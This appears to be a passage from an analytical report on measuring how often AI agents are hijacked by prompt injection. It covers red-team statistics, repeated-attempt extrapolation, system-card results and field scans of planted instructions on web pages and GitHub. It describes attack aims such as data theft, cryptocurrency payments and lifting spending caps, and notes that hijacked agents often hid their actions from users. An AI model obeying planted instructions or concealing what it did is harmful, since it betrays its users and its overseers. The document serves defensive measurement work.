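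What the interval measures also depends on the unit that testers count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's older model Claude 2, which produced a response judged harmful for 4 of 328 test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of responses that are harmful can be different, because the same prompt can produce a harmful response on some attempts and not on others. One of the four prompts produced one about half the time. Calculating the share of harmful responses would require counts of harmful and harmless responses for every prompt.

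None of these corrections makes the attacks in a test more like the ones that real agents receive. An interval adjusted for clusters shows how much the Arena's rate might change with another group of similar participants. A contest ten times larger would narrow this interval, but the true success rate of criminals' emails could still lie far outside it.

### Can the ranking be right when the percentages are wrong?

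A buyer who only wants the safest agent may be able to ignore these problems if the errors affect every agent equally. The formula shows why for judge errors. If a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and counts 2% of failed attacks as successes for every agent, the reported differences between agents are on average 88% of the true ones, so the order is right on average. The same holds for any judge that is more likely to count a successful attack as a success than a failed one, if its error rates are the same for every agent.

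A judge can make different kinds of mistakes on different systems, which can distort comparisons of their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge's mistakes differ, the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. They also cite a study of a jailbreak on two older Claude models. The jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the order. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers check and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

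The choice of attacks can also change how models rank. In the Arena, the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest, and the Claude models were still the hardest to hijack when the organisers reran the collected attacks on every model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the easiest target in the contest, resisted those attacks slightly better than Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The evidence that the Claude models were the most resistant is therefore stronger than the evidence about which model was the least resistant.

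A ranking can be trusted if the agents faced the same attacks, or attackers of equal skill who hadn't practised on just one of them, and if the judge was about equally accurate on each. The gap between two agents should also be larger than a margin of error that accounts for clusters. Even then, the order holds only for the kind of attacker in the test, and the ratios between the agents' rates may be wrong. With the judge in the table, an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of 2.1%, and one with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 3.0%. The buyer would choose the right agent but might refuse to pay much extra for it, unaware that it is ten times harder to hijack.

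## How fast does the risk rise when an attacker can try again?

An attacker whose first poisoned email fails can send another. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With this formula, the email assistant's 1% risk from one attempt became about 40% from fifty. In published tests the risk rises more slowly, so applying the formula to a vendor's one-attempt rate usually gives too high a figure.

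Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for one attempt and for fifteen on a benchmark from a later round of Gray Swan's Arena. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says transferred well between models. The table below compares these rates with the formula and adds two older Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures are for an earlier Gray Swan benchmark and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card.

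| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gaps. The lowest one-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, and even with that rate the formula would give 2.2% for Opus 5 at fifteen attempts. The error also grows with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, the formula is too high by about 5 percentage points at ten attempts and 36 points at a hundred.

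Comparisons between models also change with the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about fifteen times Opus 5's after one attempt and ten times after fifteen attempts. The ratio must shrink toward one if both rates approach 100%, so a claim that one agent is "ten times safer" means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

### Why extra attempts add less and less

The formula fails because some cases are much easier to break than others. The email assistant's 1% average could come from ten equally common situations, one where an attack works 10% of the time and nine where it never works. An attacker with fifty attempts would almost always succeed in the first situation and always fail in the others, so the overall chance of success would be about 10%, not the 40% the formula gives. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the attacker is in one of the nine situations where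 trying again won't help.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 operating a computer are nearly this extreme. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, and all of them were in the same scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The formula would convert 0.54% into a 66% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, so attacks should have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios rather than one.

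The results for Opus 4.6 fit the same pattern. The 78.6% in the table matches 11 broken scenarios out of 14, and VentureBeat's figure with safeguards on, 57.1%, matches 8 out of 14. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of breaking at each attempt, almost certainly none would have survived 200 attempts. CAISI's older test, in which about a fifth of cases survived 25 attempts, also suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

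If each case has a fixed chance of breaking and its attempts are independent, differences between cases can make the true figure lower than the formula's but not higher. A case with chance p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which drops steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out. Compared with a set where every case has the average chance, the resistant cases therefore add more survivors than the vulnerable ones remove. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The upper limit may not hold if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts may then be more likely to work.

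The average over scenarios may not reflect the risk to the owner of a single assistant. An attacker with fifty attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding if the owner's set-up resembles the one scenario that broke, but might never succeed if it resembles any of the others. Owners learn more about which case applies to them by testing their own assistant repeatedly than by relying on a vendor's average.

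Real attackers may also run out of chances. Anthropic points out that they usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. For example, if each email has a 1% chance of working, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the sender blocked, an attacker who keeps trying until blocked succeeds only about 17% of the time. Without any detection, the same attacker would be certain to succeed eventually.

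### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing an agent a thousand times on every case is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SABER. It was developed for jailbreaks, where the cases are harmful requests, but the mathematics would be the same for hijacking scenarios.

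The method gives each case its own probability θ that a single attack attempt succeeds. A case then survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To find the share of all cases that survive, the tester has to average this probability over the values of θ, which nobody can observe directly.

SABER assumes that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. The density at a value θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and the average is α / (α + β). When α is below 1, the curve rises sharply as θ approaches zero, so many cases are almost immune.

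The Beta distribution makes the averaging easy. Multiplying its density by the survival probability (1 − θ)^N gives another curve of the same form, with β + N in place of β. The known area under such curves then gives an exact answer:

**unbroken share after N attempts = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N))**

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When α and β are both 1, every value of θ is equally common and the unbroken share is 1 / (N + 1). Half the cases then remain unbroken after one attempt, which is correct because the average θ is 50%.

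When N is large, the ratio Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which leaves a simple law:

**unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)**

Intuitively, the law holds because the cases that survive N attempts are mostly those whose chance of breaking per attempt is below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of cases with a chance below some small value x is proportional to x^α, so the share that survives N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The long-run risk therefore depends on how many cases are nearly immune, which can't be determined from the average success rate.

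Under SABER's law, the share of cases still unbroken falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is much slower than if all cases were equally vulnerable, where every extra hundred attempts would cut the share by a constant factor.

Feng and colleagues' preferred version avoids having to calculate C. The tester measures the success rate at n attempts and divides the law at N by the law at n, so that C cancels:

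**ASR at N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR at n attempts) × (n / N)^α**

The anchored estimator uses the success rate measured at a small number of attempts to predict the rate at a larger number. For example, if attackers have hijacked an agent in 30% of cases after 100 attempts each, the unbroken share is 0.7. With α = 0.4, the estimator multiplies that share by (100 / 1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, to get an unbroken share of 0.279 at 1,000 attempts. The predicted success rate is therefore about 72%. Assuming that every case was equally vulnerable would have given 97%.

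The prediction is only as accurate as the estimate of α. If α is between 0.3 and 0.5, the success rate at 1,000 attempts is between 65% and 78%. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies that it grows more slowly, since a smaller α leaves more cases unbroken.

To estimate α, the tester counts the successful attacks in each case, and SABER finds the values of α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable. This allows for the possibility that some cases with no successes survived by luck. A case with a 0.5% chance of breaking per attempt has about a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it. If the tester treated each case's observed rate as its true chance, a case that survived all 100 attempts would be recorded as immune. That approach therefore tends to understate the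 risk at 1,000 attempts, while using the overall average for every case overstates it.

### How accurate were the predictions?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of three automated jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. For each combination, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the actual result. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for predictions that used the observed rates directly.

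The largest error was about 6 percentage points, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations. Most of these errors were small, but a defender would prefer overestimates.

In every combination the experiment tested, the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts was at least 72%, so the researchers had plenty of successes from which to estimate α. But a tester who attacks a more resistant agent may have only a handful of successes, or none. Estimates also get worse with fewer cases. SABER's average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 points with 40. Anthropic's coding test has 40 scenarios, and its computer-use test has only 14.

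A Beta distribution also implies that every case breaks if the attacker keeps trying. That may be roughly true of jailbreaks, but an agent that lacks the tool an attack needs will never carry it out. If some cases are immune, the attack success rate would level off below 100%, which the law doesn't allow for, and SABER would overestimate the risk.

For Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution that matches the attack success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at a hundred, but the actual rate was 63%. A curve can therefore match the rates at one and ten attempts and still be off by more than 20 percentage points at a hundred. The comparison isn't a fair test of SABER, which uses the counts from every case instead of two averages.

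Judge errors build up over repeated attempts and carry over into SABER's predictions. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much a judge's randomness can add to jailbreak success rates. On a small set of prompts, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge. A program that checks for a forbidden tool call wouldn't have this randomness.

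SABER's most important assumption is that the attacker keeps using the same method and that each attempt is independent of the others. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β apply only to a particular attacker, model, judge and set of cases. An attacker who studies why the first hundred attempts failed and then changes the approach counts as a different attacker, so the estimated α no longer applies.

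### What do zero successes prove?

Some tests end without a single success, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. They still set a limit on how high the true rate is likely to be. If each of n independent cases has a chance p of breaking, all of them survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

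With 129 cases, the upper bound is about 2.3%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, since the bound is not an estimate of it.

For Opus 5's best-known result, Anthropic tested it as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and reported no successful hijacks with its strongest safeguards on. This led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combine detectors that inspect incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The result doesn't apply to an agent that runs without them.

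The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar results. With auto mode off, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48, and all of them came from just 11 scenarios, where nearly half of the attempts worked.

Counting scenarios is safer than counting attempts, and by that count up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could break within ten attempts. If those scenarios broke at every attempt and the rest never did, the success rate per attempt could also be as high as 2.3%, ten times the bound from counting attempts. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks with or without extended reasoning, but both runs used the same scenarios, so combining them into 258 cases would overstate the evidence.

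Ten attempts per scenario are also too few to rule out weaknesses that a persistent attacker could exploit. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in every scenario, there would be about an 8% chance that all 1,290 attempts failed, so the result doesn't rule out that success rate at the usual 95% level. At that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts per scenario would break about 18% of the scenarios.

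In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed a hundred attempts per environment. With improved safeguards on, 1.4% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The fall from 1.4% to zero in the newer test probably reflects real progress, but the newer test also allowed only a tenth as many attempts. The denominators differ too, because the earlier rate excluded attacks that the agent never encountered, while Anthropic chose the newer scenarios so that the agent would always see the attack.

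With auto mode on, one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, while none succeeded against Opus 5. One broken scenario in 129 gives an upper bound of about 3.6%, and zero gives 2.3%, so this difference alone can't show which model is safer. The evidence that Opus 5 is safer comes from the runs with auto mode off, where attackers broke 81 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Opus 5.

As with any red-team test, these bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Anthropic chose strong attacks and kept the scenarios out of training, so the rate on ordinary web pages may be lower.

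### Rates by setting and safeguard

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports results by setting, safeguard and number of attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning. The safeguards were detectors in the coding and computer-use settings and auto mode in the browser setting.

| Setting | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
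|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Off | 7.03%, 23 | 0.56%, 13 | 0.31%, 7 | 0.45%, 8 |
| Coding | On | 2.09%, 15 | 0.18%, 4 | 0.09%, 5 | 0.41%, 11 |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Off | 7.14%, 7 | 0.54%, 1 | 2.25%, 4 | 0.82%, 4 |
| Computer use | On | 5.11%, 8 | 0.25%, 1 | 1.46%, 4 | 0.46%, 3 |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Off | 31.5%, 81 | 3.70%, 11 | 0.93%, 9 | 29.7%, 71 |
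| Browser | On | 0.08%, 1 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |

A model's resistance to hijacking in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Mythos 5 resisted about as well as Opus 5 in coding, but with safeguards off it was eight times as easy to hijack in the browser. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to hijack in both coding and the browser, but attackers succeeded against it in four computer-use scenarios and against Opus 5 in only one.

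In coding, the detectors stopped about two thirds of the successful attempts on Opus 5 but only about a tenth of those on Mythos 5. With the detectors on, the number of broken coding scenarios on Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance, since detectors are unlikely to help attackers. A scenario counts as broken if even one of 200 attempts succeeds, so the count is sensitive to luck when successes are rare.

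The two measures can also rank the same systems differently. Opus 4.8 was tested operating a computer with and without extended reasoning. Without it, a smaller share of attempts succeeded (6.21% versus 7.14%), but at least one attempt succeeded in more scenarios (9 versus 7). Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal between two jailbreak methods, one of which was less successful at the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Which measure matters depends on whether the system's owner expects many attackers who try once or a few who keep trying.

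Comparisons between system cards are less reliable. The figures for Fable 5.1 given earlier, 9.26% of coding attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios, come from a later Anthropic card. Its predecessor, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, whose figures were 0.45% and 8 of 40 in a test with the same number of scenarios and attempts. The new model may be easier to hijack, or the attacker may have improved. In the test of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, Shade applied what it had learned from practising on earlier models, so fresh practice could have made it much more effective. Separating these explanations would require testing both models against the same version of the attacker.

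Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and an upgrade to Fable and Mythos in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every hijacking test in the card, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some settings.

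### Which developers publish comparable numbers?

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about the hijacking of their own systems. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no hijacking results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta tested its Llama software on AgentDojo but gave no results for repeated attempts. The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google have since changed what they publish.

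In Anthropic's own tests on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time on Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time on Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer. The rates for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so the difference in setup would if anything favour its rivals. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because contest participants had developed attacks against that model.

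Even Anthropic's tables omit the number of successes in each scenario, which an outsider would need to apply SABER. The 45 or so successful coding attempts on Opus 5 came from 13 scenarios. They could have been spread evenly, at three or four per scenario, which would mean that most of the 13 break about once in 60 attempts. Or 33 could have come from one scenario and one from each of the others, in which case those 12 rarely break. A column of 40 counts would show how the successes were distributed and let buyers predict the rate at 1,000 attempts themselves.

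## How often do deployed agents meet real attacks?

Red-team tests can estimate how likely an attack is to work, but the yearly formula also needs the share of items that carry an attack. The email example used an invented share of one in 10,000. Researchers have measured the share for the public web and for the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody has published a comparable figure for email.

### Planted instructions on the public web

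In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and found 27,860 matches. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two reviewers sorted the matches and found that more than half were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 websites.

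The study's headline total of 15,387 includes another 3,312 instructions that the researchers found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These cases help show what planted instructions are meant to achieve, but they can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are, because the researchers retrieved only results that contained the phrases.

| Aim | Instructions (some have several aims) |
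|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Website operators wrote about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl and aimed most of them at the programs that collect web content for AI systems. Visitors' comments and posts contained only 2%. An agent that follows an instruction on a page to print random numbers has been hijacked, but this usually does its owner little harm.

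Many of the instructions were old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction, as did 93% of the copies from three months earlier. The sample includes only instructions that survived until October 2025, so a typical instruction may not last as long.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions, giving each model every page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

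| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows an instruction was hidden, so the model is more likely to treat the instruction as ordinary content. Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The low rates for the two longest formats are partly misleading because many pages were too long for the model to process.

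These rates come from a single task without tools, so they don't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action. They also weight the 100 instructions equally, although the most common template accounted for more than a fifth of all the instructions found. The average over real encounters could therefore be quite different.

### Mostly pranks and self-promotion

Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots and published its findings in April 2026. It used software to look for common phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place, and had people check the results. Google mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. A few instructions were aimed at stealing data or deleting the user's files. These were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted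 the methods researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary in size between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

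The security firm Forcepoint ran its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. But reused templates are weak evidence of organised crime. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common was a request for random numbers.

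### How many would a browsing agent meet?

Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, an agent that reads 200 pages a day (73,000 a year) would meet about 0.6 such pages a year, or one every 20 months. The headline total of about 15,000 instructions is too high for this estimate because it includes the Censys and Shodan cases and counts a page with several instructions more than once. Using it would give 1.25 per 100,000 pages, or 0.9 a year.

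Even the lower figure is a poor guide to how often any particular agent will meet these instructions. It applies to an agent that picks pages at random from the archive, but the affected pages belong to 285 of nearly 25 million websites. An agent will meet none of the instructions unless it visits one of those sites, but it could meet dozens in a day if it works through an affected job board. The researchers found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains, where many agents probably do most of their reading.

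How often an agent meets attacks also depends on what data it receives. At least 45% of the instructions in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends along with a page, so an agent that reads only the page itself never sees them.

Most of the instructions aren't malicious either. In the combined data, 10 pages carried instructions to steal data and 141 carried harmful commands, such as deleting a database. Even if all 151 had come from Common Crawl, an agent reading 73,000 random pages a year would meet one about every 110 years. The estimated rate is more than 60 times higher if the owner counts all planted instructions rather than only the dangerous ones.

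Finally, a count of instructions planted on web pages can't predict how often agents face targeted attacks. Someone who wants a particular firm's documents can email its staff or send a file that the agent is bound to open, without waiting for the agent to find a page.

### What a web archive leaves out

Both scans give lower bounds on the number of planted instructions. A search for known phrases misses instructions that use unusual wording, are written in most other languages or appear inside images. A website could also show an instruction only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. It also has no access to private email or documents, where an attacker can choose the recipient.

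Code repositories need a separate search because agents receive the raw text, which can include comments that GitHub doesn't display. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a search for hidden text in 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments. The researchers chose this method after a trial search for 3,721 phrases, in which 116 of the 123 matches left after filtering were false alarms. Language models screened the hidden text, and people reviewed the 5,251 items left after the researchers removed text copied from the projects' own templates.

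The review confirmed 2,281 items with hidden instructions for AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Attacks on someone else's agent accounted for 43, about one in 3.3 million items, and one account posted 11 of them. The count leaves out attacks written in visible text, so it is also a lower bound.

Nakibly and Babo also cite a study that found planted instructions in about 1% of real résumés. The table applies these rates to agents with invented workloads.

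| What the agent reads | What counts | Rate per 100,000 items | Items read a year | Expected encounters a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Any planted instruction | 0.8 | 73,000 | 0.6 |
| Web pages | Data theft or harmful commands | at most 0.013 | 73,000 | at most 0.009 |
| GitHub items | Any hidden instruction for AI | 1.6 | 10,000 | 0.16 |
| GitHub items | Attacks | 0.03 | 10,000 | 0.003 |
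| Résumés | Any planted instruction | about 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |

The rate is probably high because job applicants know that software may read their résumés and have an obvious reason to influence it. An encounter rate from one setting therefore can't be used as an estimate for another, and the owner of an email assistant can't use any of these rates to judge whether one in 10,000 is too high or too low.

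### One project, four attacks

Attacks are spread even less evenly on GitHub than on the web, so an average rate is a poorer guide to the risk for any one project. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to six large companies and organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In nine attacks, the attackers named the target agent's tools or output fields, so they had studied how the project used it.

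Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks between March and August 2026, the most of any project. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in sequence, and the numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first attack and the last, so roughly one item in 2,000 was an attack. That is more than a thousand times the average rate, at which a maintainer would have expected the first attack to take centuries.

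People seldom delete planted instructions, though doing so takes seconds. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. The account that posted the 11 similar attacks had removed seven of its own, and maintainers had deleted an item in only one of the attacked projects. An agent that rereads old issues can encounter the same attack months later.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools, trying each attack once per model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed 8 of them, while GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models followed none. By the formula for tests without a success, those four models could still follow up to about 7% of such attacks. Projects often choose small models for agents that run on every new issue, so the agents that meet the most attacks may also be the easiest to hijack.

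### Demonstrations, attempts and victims

Many of the published hijacks of real products are researchers' demonstrations, as EchoLeak was. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps. Such work proves that an attack is possible, but it can't show how often criminals use that attack, because researchers choose their targets and publish mainly their successes.

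Security firms have also seen attempts by people who were not doing research. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with instructions meant to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Finding a planted instruction doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes attacks seen in the firm's monitoring data but, as Khodayari and colleagues note, doesn't estimate how common they are.

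In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements on criminal forums for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions for hijacking AI agents. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one that its user never accepted.

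*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools to wider attention in August, but it draws on Proofpoint's findings, so it isn't independent evidence. Proofpoint says it hasn't seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale, and it doubts whether agents would process some of the PDF files as intended. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch while tricking people still works. A price list shows that sellers expect customers, but we can't tell from it how many attacks those customers have sent or how many succeeded.

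It is sometimes unclear whether an attack is research or crime. Six of the 43 attacks on GitHub tried to send data to services that security researchers favour for proving that an attack works, but that criminals can also use. Nakibly and Babo counted these six as attacks because the services could receive real passwords.

An attacker can also be an established company. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company said in December 2026 that it would stop. Agents encountered these prompts in ordinary use, but a search for criminal activity would probably have missed them.

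The public record contains few criminal hijacks with identified victims and known losses. Incident databases can't fill this gap on their own, because they include only cases that someone noticed, recognised as a hijack and made public. A security firm's monitoring data covers only its own customers and the attacks its software can detect.

### Two missing counts

A real-world hijacking rate is the number of hijacks divided by the number of tasks, emails or pages. Nobody publishes how many tasks deployed agents perform or how many outside items they read, so the denominator is unknown. A hundred hijacks a year would be alarming if agents performed a million tasks in that time, but negligible if they performed a hundred billion.

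The numerator, the number of successful hijacks, is missing because a hijack may leave no visible sign. Agents in the Arena often hid what they had done from the user, and a firm's own security software may not detect it either. BeyondMachines, a cybersecurity website, describes a demonstration called ShadowLeak, in which an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data. The leak took place entirely within OpenAI's cloud, where the victim's defences could not detect it. A victim who later discovers that a password was stolen may never learn that an agent leaked it.

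Suppose three hijacks become public in a year. If between 1% and 50% of hijacks become public, the true number is between 6 and 300. If agents performed between 1 billion and 100 billion tasks that year, the rate is between about one hijack per 17 billion tasks and one per 3 million. These two unknowns make the highest estimate 5,000 times the lowest, and counting the public cases more carefully wouldn't narrow the range.

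### What logs and reporting rules could supply

Companies that run agents could use their own logs to estimate how often those agents meet real attacks. The logs can include what an agent read and which tools it called afterwards. A company could draw a random sample of the emails its agents read, count those that carry an attack, and check whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted. This would estimate both how often agents encounter attacks and how often those attacks succeed, neither of which a red-team test can measure.

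The sample would have to be large, because it needs to contain about 100 attacks to estimate the share of items that are attacks to within roughly 20%, even if the attacks are independent. Finding 100 takes, on average, a million emails at one attack per 10,000 emails, or 330 million items at GitHub's rate.

Software would have to do most of the searching, and its false alarms could swamp the real attacks, as a judge's errors can in a red-team test. At GitHub's rate, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000 would raise about 330 false alarms for every attack. Nakibly and Babo's language models labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but people confirmed only 32 of those. Another 11 attacks were among the items the models had labelled as something else. A company that published its detector's raw count could therefore overstate the number of attacks more than twentyfold.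 To correct the count, it would need people to check the flagged items and a sample of the rest, which raises privacy problems when the items are customers' emails.

Website operators also have some evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instructions that act as traps, for example by asking an AI visitor to contact a particular address. An operator who keeps records can count the agents that obeyed, but usually can't tell how many others read the instruction and ignored it.

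Governments could require companies to report confirmed hijacks, including how the attack arrived, which agent it affected, what the agent did and what harm resulted. Overlapping reports would also help estimate how many hijacks go unnoticed. Suppose a provider finds 40 hijacks by searching its logs, customers independently report 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The provider found 40% of the hijacks that customers reported. If it also found about 40% of all hijacks, its 40 cases suggest a total of about 100. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. The estimate would be too low if conspicuous hijacks were more likely to appear on both lists, and neither list would include a hijack that leaves no trace.

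A reporting rule would also have to cover the number of tasks and outside items that agents handle. Without those totals, readers couldn't tell whether agents were becoming safer, because reported hijacks could rise simply as more people used agents, even if each agent had become safer.

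## Can insurers price the risk of a hijacked agent?

Insurers have evidence that the public lacks, because customers who want compensation have to report their losses. Insurers also lose money if they underestimate the chance of a loss, so they have a reason to estimate it carefully.

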